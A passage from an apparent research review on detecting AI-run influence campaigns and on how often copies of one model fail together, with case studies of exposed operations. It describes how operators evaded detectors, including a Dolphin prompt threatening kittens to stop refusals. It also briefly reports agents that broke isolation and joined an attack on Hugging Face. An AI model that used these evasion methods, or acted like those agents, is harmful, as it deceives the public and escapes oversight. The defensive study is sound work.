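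Lowering the detection threshold catches more of the campaign's channels but also flags more real ones. At the threshold that caught eight of the ten persona channels, the semantic detector also flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32. For the campaigns with four story posts a day, catching the same share meant flagging at most 0.3% of the real channels.

The errors also varied by type of channel. In the quiet persona campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the alternative-geopolitics channels, 29% of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The lexical detector, by contrast, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war, although there were only eight of them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the channels most likely to be wrongly flagged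 are those that relay the same agencies or echo one another. These channels aren't independent of each other either, but the reason is innocent, or at least open.

The invented campaigns may have been simpler than real ones. Their channels had two weeks of history, no human staff and no means of adapting to the detector. All the channels in a campaign told the same story, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector could connect two campaigns with different goals.

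### When ordinary channels are written by the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram. Qwen2.5 wrote for 100 ordinary channels, each based on a real channel's description, habits and eight of its past posts, while 20 official and state-media channels replayed their real messages. Every detector failed in this simulation, which the researchers had expected to be only a harder version of the first test. The semantic detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, even for reworded campaigns of the kind it had detected perfectly in real data.

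The campaign didn't stand out for its similarity, mainly because the simulated channels around it were just as similar to one another. With no campaign present, their median semantic score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels they imitated, so by this measure they were about 40 times more alike.

One can express the loss as a change in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a channel belongs to a campaign by the share of campaign channels flagged, divided by the share of ordinary channels flagged. The researchers set the detector to catch 80% of campaign channels each time:

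| Setting | Ordinary channels flagged | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Real channels, four story posts a day | at most 0.3% | over 250 |
| Real channels, quiet persona campaign | 16.6% | about 5 |
| Simulated channels, same model as the campaign | 52–60% | about 1.4 |

A shared signature is therefore evidence of a campaign only as long as other posts on the platform lack it. The model fingerprint has the same limit, but evidence of coordination could make up for it. If one model wrote nearly everything on a platform, similarity of meaning could no longer show coordination, and investigators would need evidence that the model had no part in producing.

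No real platform is close to this extreme, and the factor of 40 reflects more than shared weights. The simulated channels read the same official news and one another's posts, and half their messages were about the conflict, compared with a quarter of messages on the real channels. The campaign channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so their story made up a smaller share of what they posted. Honest people who write with AI mostly bring their own subjects and opinions, and they use several different models. Still, the direction of the effect suggests that semantic detectors will get worse as AI writes more of the ordinary traffic.

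A successful campaign also made detection harder, because a detector that looks only at content can confuse the people a campaign has persuaded with the people running it. When some ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 channels repeated its story in their own posts, compared with none when the campaign's posts were hidden. In the runs with reworded text, the semantic detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the story.

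### What a common goal adds

A campaign can stand out even when the same model writes the ordinary posts around it. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 50 accounts, all run by Llama 3.3. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other forty had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Posts by the campaign agents had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. Because both groups used the same model, the model can't explain the gap, which presumably comes from the campaign agents' shared goal and hashtag.

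The agents needed very little organisation to amplify one another. In the simplest setting, they didn't know who their teammates were. Teammates made up only 9 of the other 49 accounts, yet 82% of the agents' re-shares went to one another. In a second setting, the researchers told the agents who was on their team, and in a third, the researchers let them discuss strategy every five rounds.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
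|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Most of the similarity was there from the start. Copies of a model are therefore not independent just because they have no information about one another, at least if they have the same instructions.

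This result seems to conflict with the simulated Telegram, where the campaign blended in with ordinary activity. The most likely explanation is that Antonakaki and Ioannidis's campaign channels diluted the story with more than ten ordinary posts for each post that pushed it, while Orlando and colleagues' agents had only the campaign to pursue. Orlando and colleagues also compared group averages and did not test a detector, which has to pick out individual accounts. Their simulation was small, with three runs per setting.

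These ten agents shared a goal. Campaigns with different goals might still resemble one another, depending on how similar a model's texts remain when its task changes.

### How alike one model's texts are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied sameness in AI writing by giving language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collecting 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, the embeddings of one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

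If that is typical, an operator gains less variety than one might expect by switching models. Jiang and colleagues give a similar warning about systems that combine several models. But the figures are less striking against a more suitable baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural comparison is with other answers to the same request, since any two sensible answers to one request share a subject, a language and a format. Answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests.

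Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The second figure is two to three times as high, which is a real difference but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implies. Nobody knows how much of the difference is peculiar to AI, because neither study has human answers to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that a language model had written most of what they received.

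Their own experiments do show strong convergence in places. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Across twelve topics, the most effective rewordings of the request cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. One of these rewordings cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, so a persona may vary a model's wording more than its ideas.

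In the reanalysis, answers to different requests had a median embedding similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two models did. These embeddings respond to subject and meaning, so a shared model adds almost nothing to the similarity once the subject changes. The semantic detector that found every loud Telegram campaign would therefore probably not connect a story about aid convoys with a campaign in a trade union election, even if the same model wrote both. Word habits, which classifiers use to identify a model, are a better prospect for linking separate campaigns.

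### Signals outside the text

Investigators can also compare how accounts behave. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each account's history as a string of letters, with T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply. They split the string into sessions at long pauses and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Accounts in the same campaign changed in very similar ways, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the accounts were not acting independently.

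On 32 past Twitter campaigns, a classifier using these changes had an average F1 score of 0.88. Detectors based on posting times, hashtags and retweets averaged 0.76, 0.56 and 0.53. Scores varied widely between campaigns. The retweet detector scored 0.99 on one Ugandan and one Chinese campaign but zero on nine others, so a detector's success against one campaign doesn't reliably predict its success against another.

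The classifier learned from other accounts in the same campaign, so its score applies when investigators have already identified some of the accounts and are looking for the rest. The score suggests that identifying some accounts can help expose many of the others. However, each test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, and precision would be lower on a platform where campaign accounts are rare.

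The patterns of change varied between campaigns, which suggests that knowing one campaign's pattern may not help much in finding another. But these campaigns had various operators, and many relied on people. Nobody has made the same comparison for several campaigns run by one model.

The evidence on accounts that actually used AI comes largely from one botnet, fox8, whose 1,140 accounts spread cryptocurrency scams with text from ChatGPT. The older signals, retweets and posting times, did best here, each with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for behaviour change. *TRACE-Bot*, which combines text, behaviour and profile details, classified 98.5% of the accounts in this dataset correctly. It did equally well with the profile details alone, and without them its accuracy fell to 92.8%. Removing AI-text detector scores from its inputs lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

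These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The human accounts came from older datasets, and Ariyarathne and colleagues note that the bots posted on noticeably different timelines. A classifier that uses the dates when an account was created or active may partly be distinguishing the datasets rather than bots from humans.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, argues more broadly for relying on an account's age, followers and profile instead of its text. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, these features gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features, and combining the two raised it only to 0.981. Rewriting the bots' posts to resemble human ones lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. It left the account-history classifier's AUC essentially unchanged, since account history doesn't depend on what the posts say. However,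 this collection made the task easy, because 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge and only 1% of the bots did. Katyal also excludes stolen accounts and those that operators have built up over a long time.

Account history could help connect campaigns that have no message in common, although it is a way of judging accounts one at a time and doesn't show who runs them. If an operator opens accounts for a hundred campaigns in the same month, those accounts will have similar creation dates, however different the campaigns' goals. Many ordinary people also join that month, so creation dates could narrow a search but couldn't identify the operator's accounts on their own.

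## Experiments on whether copies of one model fail together

Whether or not a detector can link two campaigns run by one model, how often they fail together depends on ρ, the correlation between their outcomes. Nobody has measured ρ for persuasion campaigns, but researchers have measured it for programs, office tasks and test questions, where failure is easy to score because there is a right answer.

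### Programs that fail on the same inputs

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities in the 1980s write 27 versions of the same anti-missile program without discussing it. Of these, 23 passed more than 99.9% of a million tests, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

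Some of the students independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

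The published counts imply an average ρ of only about 0.02 between two programs. This small correlation multiplied joint failures by ten only because each program rarely failed, so the figure, like the engineers' beta factors, does not carry over to campaigns.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a similar experiment with twelve language models and 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared which of the other tests the remaining programs failed. On average, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. They also had groups of three or five programs vote on each answer. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% and 24% when one model had written every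 program in the group.

The researchers scored each pair by how many standard deviations its shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04, and pairs from one model scored only 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. Most of this dependence must therefore come from something that different models share, such as tests that are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function predicts. Using copies of one model mattered more on unusual inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, where the average rose to 3.39 and the gap to 0.78.

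Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. A persona is also a prompt, so this is some evidence against relying on personas to make failures independent. But personas may matter more in an influence campaign, because an audience may respond to one voice and ignore another, while a program's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it.

### Two agents with the same weights

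In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied only how much two AI agents had in common. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always ran Mistral Small and passed its work to the second. The second agent also ran Mistral Small in 6,000 tasks, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 in the remaining 6,000.

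When both agents ran Mistral Small, the first failed 39.4% of tasks and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent, which gives a ρ of 0.92. The odds that the second agent failed were about 780 times higher when the first had failed than when it had succeeded. They were about 130 times higher when the second agent ran the smaller Mistral model instead, and about 107 times higher when it ran Gemma. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the dependence, but using one from a different company did not clearly reduce it further.

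The second agent worked from the first one's output, so some of its failures may have followed from the first agent's errors. This effect is probably large, because Mistral Small failed only about 6% of tasks when a stronger model, Grok 4.5, went first. But the dependence also appeared when the agents never saw each other's work. In those set-ups, the reported figures for two copies of Mistral Small imply a ρ of about 0.85. The agents also ran at a low temperature, which limits randomness, and copies with more varied output might fail together somewhat less often.

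METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of an incident at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This suggests their failures were partly correlated, but the agents were based on several models and influenced one another, so the incident can't be used to estimate ρ for separate copies of one model.

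The way a model writes may be a better guide to its independence from other models than the company behind it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers together in pairs, since texts that share more patterns compress into a smaller file. They adjusted for how often each character occurred, then checked how often the models chose the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

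Pairs of models with the most similar patterns had an average shared-error score of 0.167, where zero is chance, and pairs with the least similar patterns averaged 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The link between a model's signature and its failures is modest. An operator who chose models that write very differently might become harder to detect and gain some independence between the models' failures, though even the least similar models shared more errors than chance would predict.

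### When every model fails

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) used 67 language models from 21 companies and 330 maths problems to measure how often a whole group fails together. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total. A one-factor statistical model like Vasicek's, fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models, predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about two and a half times as high. A version that used each pair's own correlation predicted only 2.3%.

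Seventeen problems are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. But the pattern supports Chen's explanation that some problems make every model fail for a shared reason. The one-factor prediction was accurate for two models and became less accurate for larger groups. In a one-factor model, every attempt has some chance of success, however unfavourable the common factor, so with enough attempts one will eventually succeed. This does not hold when a shared flaw makes every attempt fail.

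Portfolio-style formulas can therefore overestimate the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, Vasicek's model gave a 26% chance of at least one success from 100 attempts and 76% from 10,000. If part of the correlation comes from a flaw that no attempt can avoid, the 76% figure is less reliable than the 26% figure. Chen's factor of two and a half does not apply directly to this example, because the model already gives a 74% chance that all 100 attempts fail.

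The r in Vasicek's formula is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, which was 0.78. The correlation between their right and wrong answers was lower, averaging 0.53. Using 0.53 as r would have predicted that all the models fail on only 0.16% of problems, about 32 times too few.

The format of a task can matter as much as its subject. When 52 models were tested on 130 multiple-choice science questions, they never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Answer options give even a badly mistaken model a chance to guess correctly. Persuasion has no list of answers to guess from, so the version without options is probably the better comparison.

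### Independent runs with a shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated what copies of a model share from what varies between runs. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that called for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1, and divided the error of run k on question j into three parts:

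$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}.$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the additional error that all its runs share on question j, and uⱼₖ is the deviation of a single run.

After the researchers subtracted the shared error, the deviations of two runs were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But for the median model, differences in the shared error, cⱼ, accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors. If a model's answers to a question are on average a hundred times too high, one run may be 90 times too high and another 110, and their average will still be a hundred times too high. Teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the runs had also been unbiased on each question.

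This fits the mixture model, in which only the shared P makes attempts correlate. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the total variance splits in the same way:

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(P)+E[P(1-P)].$$

The first term is the variance in P between tasks, and the second is the chance variation that remains when P is known. The first term's share of the total is ρ, and the 90.6% is the same kind of ratio, with errors in place of successes. Runs can therefore have a correlation of about 0.9 when a question's average error is unknown and still be nearly independent once it is known.

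After three rounds of debate between copies, their answers were 93% less spread out, but the shared part of their error had hardly changed. An operator who asked several copies to review and debate a campaign plan might likewise get closer agreement but no better advice.

The estimates of ρ for copies are high in all these experiments:

| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
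| Office tasks, second agent uses the first one's work (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Office tasks, no contact (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | about 0.85 | – |
| Test questions (Chen) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 0.59 |

With a ρ of 0.8, the effective number of independent attempts can't exceed 1.25, however many copies there are. But in every row both copies had the same task, which for an operator would be like repeating a campaign on the same audience. Campaigns aimed at unrelated audiences are more like different questions, each with its own cⱼ, so a ρ of 0.9 would probably be much too high for them.

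Some of a model's errors do recur across questions. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and this tendency explained a median of 17% of the variance in cⱼ. A similar tendency in persuasion, such as always using the same kind of argument, could weaken campaigns that have nothing else in common.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

The earlier calculations used a beta distribution for P mainly because the algebra is easy. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that distributions of a similar shape fit some real AI tasks. They analysed repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and repeated attacks meant to make models comply with 159 harmful requests.

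The chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail falls exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, that chance fell much more slowly for most models, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. This is because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/k, and how quickly their number shrinks depends on how many problems have chances very close to zero. The average follows this power law when the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero.

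For a beta distribution, b equals the parameter a, which was 0.09 in the example with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. This is why ten times as many attempts reduced the chance of total failure by only about a fifth. But the success rate against one small Llama model rose faster than a power law, because attackers eventually succeeded with every request and no nearly hopeless cases slowed the average.

These results are for repeated attempts at the same problem. An operator who tries a new audience each time avoids the slowdown if it comes from variation in how hard audiences are to persuade, since a hopeless audience uses up only one attempt. A new audience doesn't help if the slowdown comes from variation in the model's own ability to persuade. The experiments also don't account for targets learning from earlier attempts.

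### What persuasion experiments add

Estimating ρ for campaigns therefore requires knowing how much of the variation in their results comes from the model and how much from the audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment. Almost 77,000 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinion towards the model's side by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and by an average of 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

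In one comparison of four recent models, the effect ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points, and both extremes came from versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. The instructions also mattered. Telling a model to use facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the conversation to the person added only 0.43 points. That gain would probably be larger if different people needed very different arguments, so this is weak evidence that a message which fails with one audience will often fail with another.

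The experiment also suggests a possible common cause of failure. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. A model that relies on making many factual claims may do badly wherever people distrust facts from strangers. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. If few would, every campaign that depends on long conversations would be less effective at the same time.

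Switching models may not change persuasiveness much, though the evidence is weak. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models steered shoppers towards sponsored products, which people would have picked 20% of the time by chance. No two models differed significantly. But when the models had to persuade subtly, the estimated share of shoppers who picked sponsored products ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across models, so the experiment may have been too small to detect real differences.

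Results also vary between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between messages written by models and by people, and attributed about 76% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. The 76% is not an estimate of ρ, because it combines differences in models, audiences and methods. The studies also compared models with human writers, so an audience that nobody could persuade would show no difference between them.

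Even a good estimate of ρ for opinions may also be wrong for a campaign that aims to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who discussed a neutral topic with one, but the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated.

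In a rough calculation with Vasicek's one-factor model, the chance that at least one campaign succeeds depends heavily on how much an AI model's effect varies between audiences. The calculation treats the AI model's general ability to persuade as the common factor and assumes that everything else depends on the audience. The effects of the four AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison have a variance of about 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If one AI model's effect varies between audiences with a standard deviation of 5 points, the common factor accounts for 2/(2+25) of the variance, so r is about 0.07. With an average success chance of 1%, a hundred campaigns then have a 55% chance of at least one success, fairly close to the 63% for independent campaigns. If the standard deviation between audiences is only 2 points, r is about 0.33 and the chance falls to 33%.

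The corresponding values of ρ are about 0.006 and 0.06, far below those for copies that do the same task. Both are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that audiences have nothing in common and that the spread of four models captures all the uncertainty about a new one. A better estimate would need results from several models, each tested on many separate audiences. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models, but its first study covers only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, which is too few to estimate how much a model's effect varies between issues.

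## What linked the accounts in operations that were caught

Real operations provide evidence about exposure but little about ρ, because operators don't publish how many people each campaign persuaded. Investigators have explained, sometimes in detail, how they worked out that accounts posing as strangers belonged to the same operation. Most of their cases, like the detection experiments, involve many personas pushing one message. A few involve several clients or countries, and these provide more evidence about the linkage probability.

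### Messages that readers were not supposed to see

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found fox8, the cryptocurrency botnet that used ChatGPT, because some of its bots tweeted ChatGPT's refusals. These refusals often included a phrase identifying the writer as an AI language model. In 2023 Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for such phrases and set aside the many real people who were quoting ChatGPT. A group of the remaining accounts promoted the same three websites, and this linked the accounts to one another.

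*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes similar leaks from at least 686 X accounts that mostly supported Republicans before the 2024 US election. In May 2024, one account posted that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, posts included notes from Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Some notes repeated the operator's instructions, such as not to mention Israel or gambling. Others referred to saving kittens, which matches a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published on his blog. The prompt tells the model that a kitten dies whenever it refuses. Anyone could have copied that prompt, so a remark about kittens would be weak evidence that two accounts had the same operator.

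The accounts' behaviour was more distinctive. They only replied to other people's posts and never answered anyone who replied to them. These habits continued after the operator replaced OpenAI's model with Dolphin, so they presumably came from the operator's software or instructions, not from either model.

The more an operator posts, the harder it is to avoid leaks. This network posted over 130,000 times. If each post independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a leak, the chance of no leaks at all would be about two in a million. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one leak would be 73%. Leaks probably aren't independent, since one badly worded instruction can cause leaks in a whole run of posts, and this clustering makes it more likely that an operator has none. A simple filter for phrases such as "language model" would also let an operator catch many leaks before posting.

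The network took sides in seven races and on two issues, and its discovery exposed all of these attempts at once. It backed Frank LaRose in Ohio's Republican Senate primary and Blake Masters in a Republican House primary in Arizona, and both lost. Their defeats provide almost no evidence about correlated failure, because a typical post got only a few dozen views and the network averaged about one like or repost for every 23 posts.

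### Habits that varied wording did not hide

An operator who prevents leaks still has to open accounts and decide when they post. *PromptPasta* (2025), a report by Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring, describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. A language model worded each reply slightly differently, and Alethea found that this made the coordination harder to detect than if the posts had been copied.

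The company's software linked the accounts mainly by their attributes and behaviour. Most had joined X in batches on the same dates, when no news event was big enough to explain a rush of new users. Some used the same profile picture. The accounts posted mostly on weekdays, between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time.

The text of the posts was weaker evidence that the accounts were linked. Replies about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, kept calling her honest and transparent, but her real supporters might do the same. One account posted what looked like a model's error message, and Alethea got an identical message from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time it tried. Alethea considers this inconclusive, and many people use Gemini for legitimate purposes.

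In mid-2025, about 140 of the accounts began posting about the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department announced in July that it would not release a client list, some defended the decision and others attacked Trump and his attorney general. A detector that looks for a shared message might have split this cluster in two, but the accounts' creation dates and posting habits still showed they belonged together.

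According to Alethea, the model followed the mood of online discussion instead of a fixed script. If so, one news story made many personas go off message at the same time, a common-cause event in a real operation. The operator may instead have wanted the personas to take both positions, perhaps to stir up an argument.

Personas failed together more plainly in a network that Graphika, another monitoring company, uncovered in late 2024. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes over 500 Telegram accounts posing as ordinary people with pro-Russian views, such as Arab immigrants in the United States. That December, a channel about migration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch on a drug raid. Within minutes, the network had posted 28 AI-written comments that treated the stunt as serious and complained about American priorities.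 Under a skincare advertisement, it posted 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and US immigration policy.

Graphika blames prompts that specified topics and ignored context. The case is good evidence that shared instructions can make many personas fail in the same way, but it provides little evidence about the effects of shared weights. A better prompt might have corrected all 28 comments. The same fault made the accounts easier to expose. Regular members of the channels called them bots, and administrators deleted posts or banned accounts. Failing to persuade and being noticed were therefore linked risks here, unlike in a simple race between success and exposure.

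Readers could recognise a bot without knowing about the other 500 accounts. Graphika linked the accounts through repeated profile images, simultaneous profile changes and similar phrasing. Some profiles also contained the prompt for writing replies.

### Email addresses and locations

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The farm used software called Meliorator to create invented people and manage their accounts. The operators registered the accounts with email addresses on the two domains. Because they owned the domains, they could create any number of addresses and receive the confirmation messages X sent to them. Ordinary readers could see nothing suspicious in the addresses, but anyone with X's registration records could find hundreds of the accounts in one search. The shared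 domains would have linked the accounts just as strongly if a different person had written the posts for each one.

Location data is often less useful for connecting accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers an Iranian operation that the company named Bogus Bylines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation's seven invented Western journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelancer. X's transparency information showed that his account there connected through a West Asian version of the Android app, and Instagram's showed that his account there was based in Iran.

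This is strong evidence that Hoskins was not who he claimed to be, but it doesn't connect him to the other six. The operators' use of ChatGPT linked all seven. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they used it to refine articles and draft the emails that offered them to editors. The Middle East Monitor also had some of the evidence in its own archive. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles published there by four of the invented authors.

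OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another operation, No Bell, in which location data pointed more closely to the operator. OpenAI started from a lead from Meta. Facebook pages posing as news outlets in several African countries had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One page, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called Farmtown5, which suggests that the operator bought it. Many of the longer articles appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, which OpenAI found on 53 articles and nowhere else. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

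The No Bell operator sometimes told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A Ghanaian website published one article after someone had deleted the dashes, leaving a garbled sentence. The edit might have confused a classifier, but OpenAI had the original text and could compare it with the published version.

### What a model's provider can see

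A provider can search its own records for a suspicious post instead of judging from the style whether its model wrote it. OpenAI did this with Fish Food, a set of ChatGPT accounts connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. It also matched a batch of generated comments to posts on four Telegram accounts, two of which were quoting the other two.

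People almost never write the same tweet independently, so an exact match is much better evidence than a fingerprint. It shows that the accounts had a common source of text, but not that one person controlled them. OpenAI could not determine how the text reached the accounts, which also posted material its models had not written.

The six tweets also provide some evidence about correlation. Two of them shared the same model, prompt and batch, but one had over 150,000 views and the other had 57. The first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the second from an account with 827. The account therefore mattered far more for reach than anything the texts had in common. View counts don't measure whether the tweets changed anyone's mind.

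The same ChatGPT user had also asked for help with a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo and options for a campaign in Madagascar. A detector that compares posts could not have connected the tweets with these plans, because the plans had no posts to compare. OpenAI found no sign on the ground of the activity the plans described.

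When OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a sham research institute, in August 2026, it used ChatGPT records to connect projects that were already running. One user had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Only some of the channels ever mentioned the institute. With audiences in five countries, the channels could reasonably count as several attempts, but OpenAI connected them through the requests for logos and summaries.

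The operators had told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, but they were less careful in text they produced without it. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

Other companies can also use a provider's discovery to start their own investigations. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta reviewed what OpenAI had shared and reported that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on academic websites. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes a similar exchange. ChatGPT accounts in Iran had written articles for five websites, some of which Microsoft had already reported, and comments for more than a dozen personas on X and one on Instagram. Meta then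 confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network. A few months later, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported that five ChatGPT accounts had produced material for that operation and for another that researchers knew by a different name.

### Reports to the boss

In some cases investigators learned more from an operation's paperwork than from its propaganda. In October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

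The user's reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Those reports led OpenAI to a hashtag on several platforms and a website it had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. None of the material OpenAI found online appeared to come from its models. So if someone involved in a campaign uses a provider's model for office work, the provider can expose the campaign even if the model didn't write its content. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that another group of accounts had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, and that those reports revealed how the group thought about avoiding detection.

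Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Bogus Bylines, is the most extreme example. It ran the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. They interviewed experts and wrote most of the centre's original content themselves. A classifier built to detect a model's writing style would have found little in their work, and their independence from one another was partly real. But the operators used ChatGPT to write their internal reports, which named the centre. Darren Linvill, one of the two researchers behind the study of the 686 accounts, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

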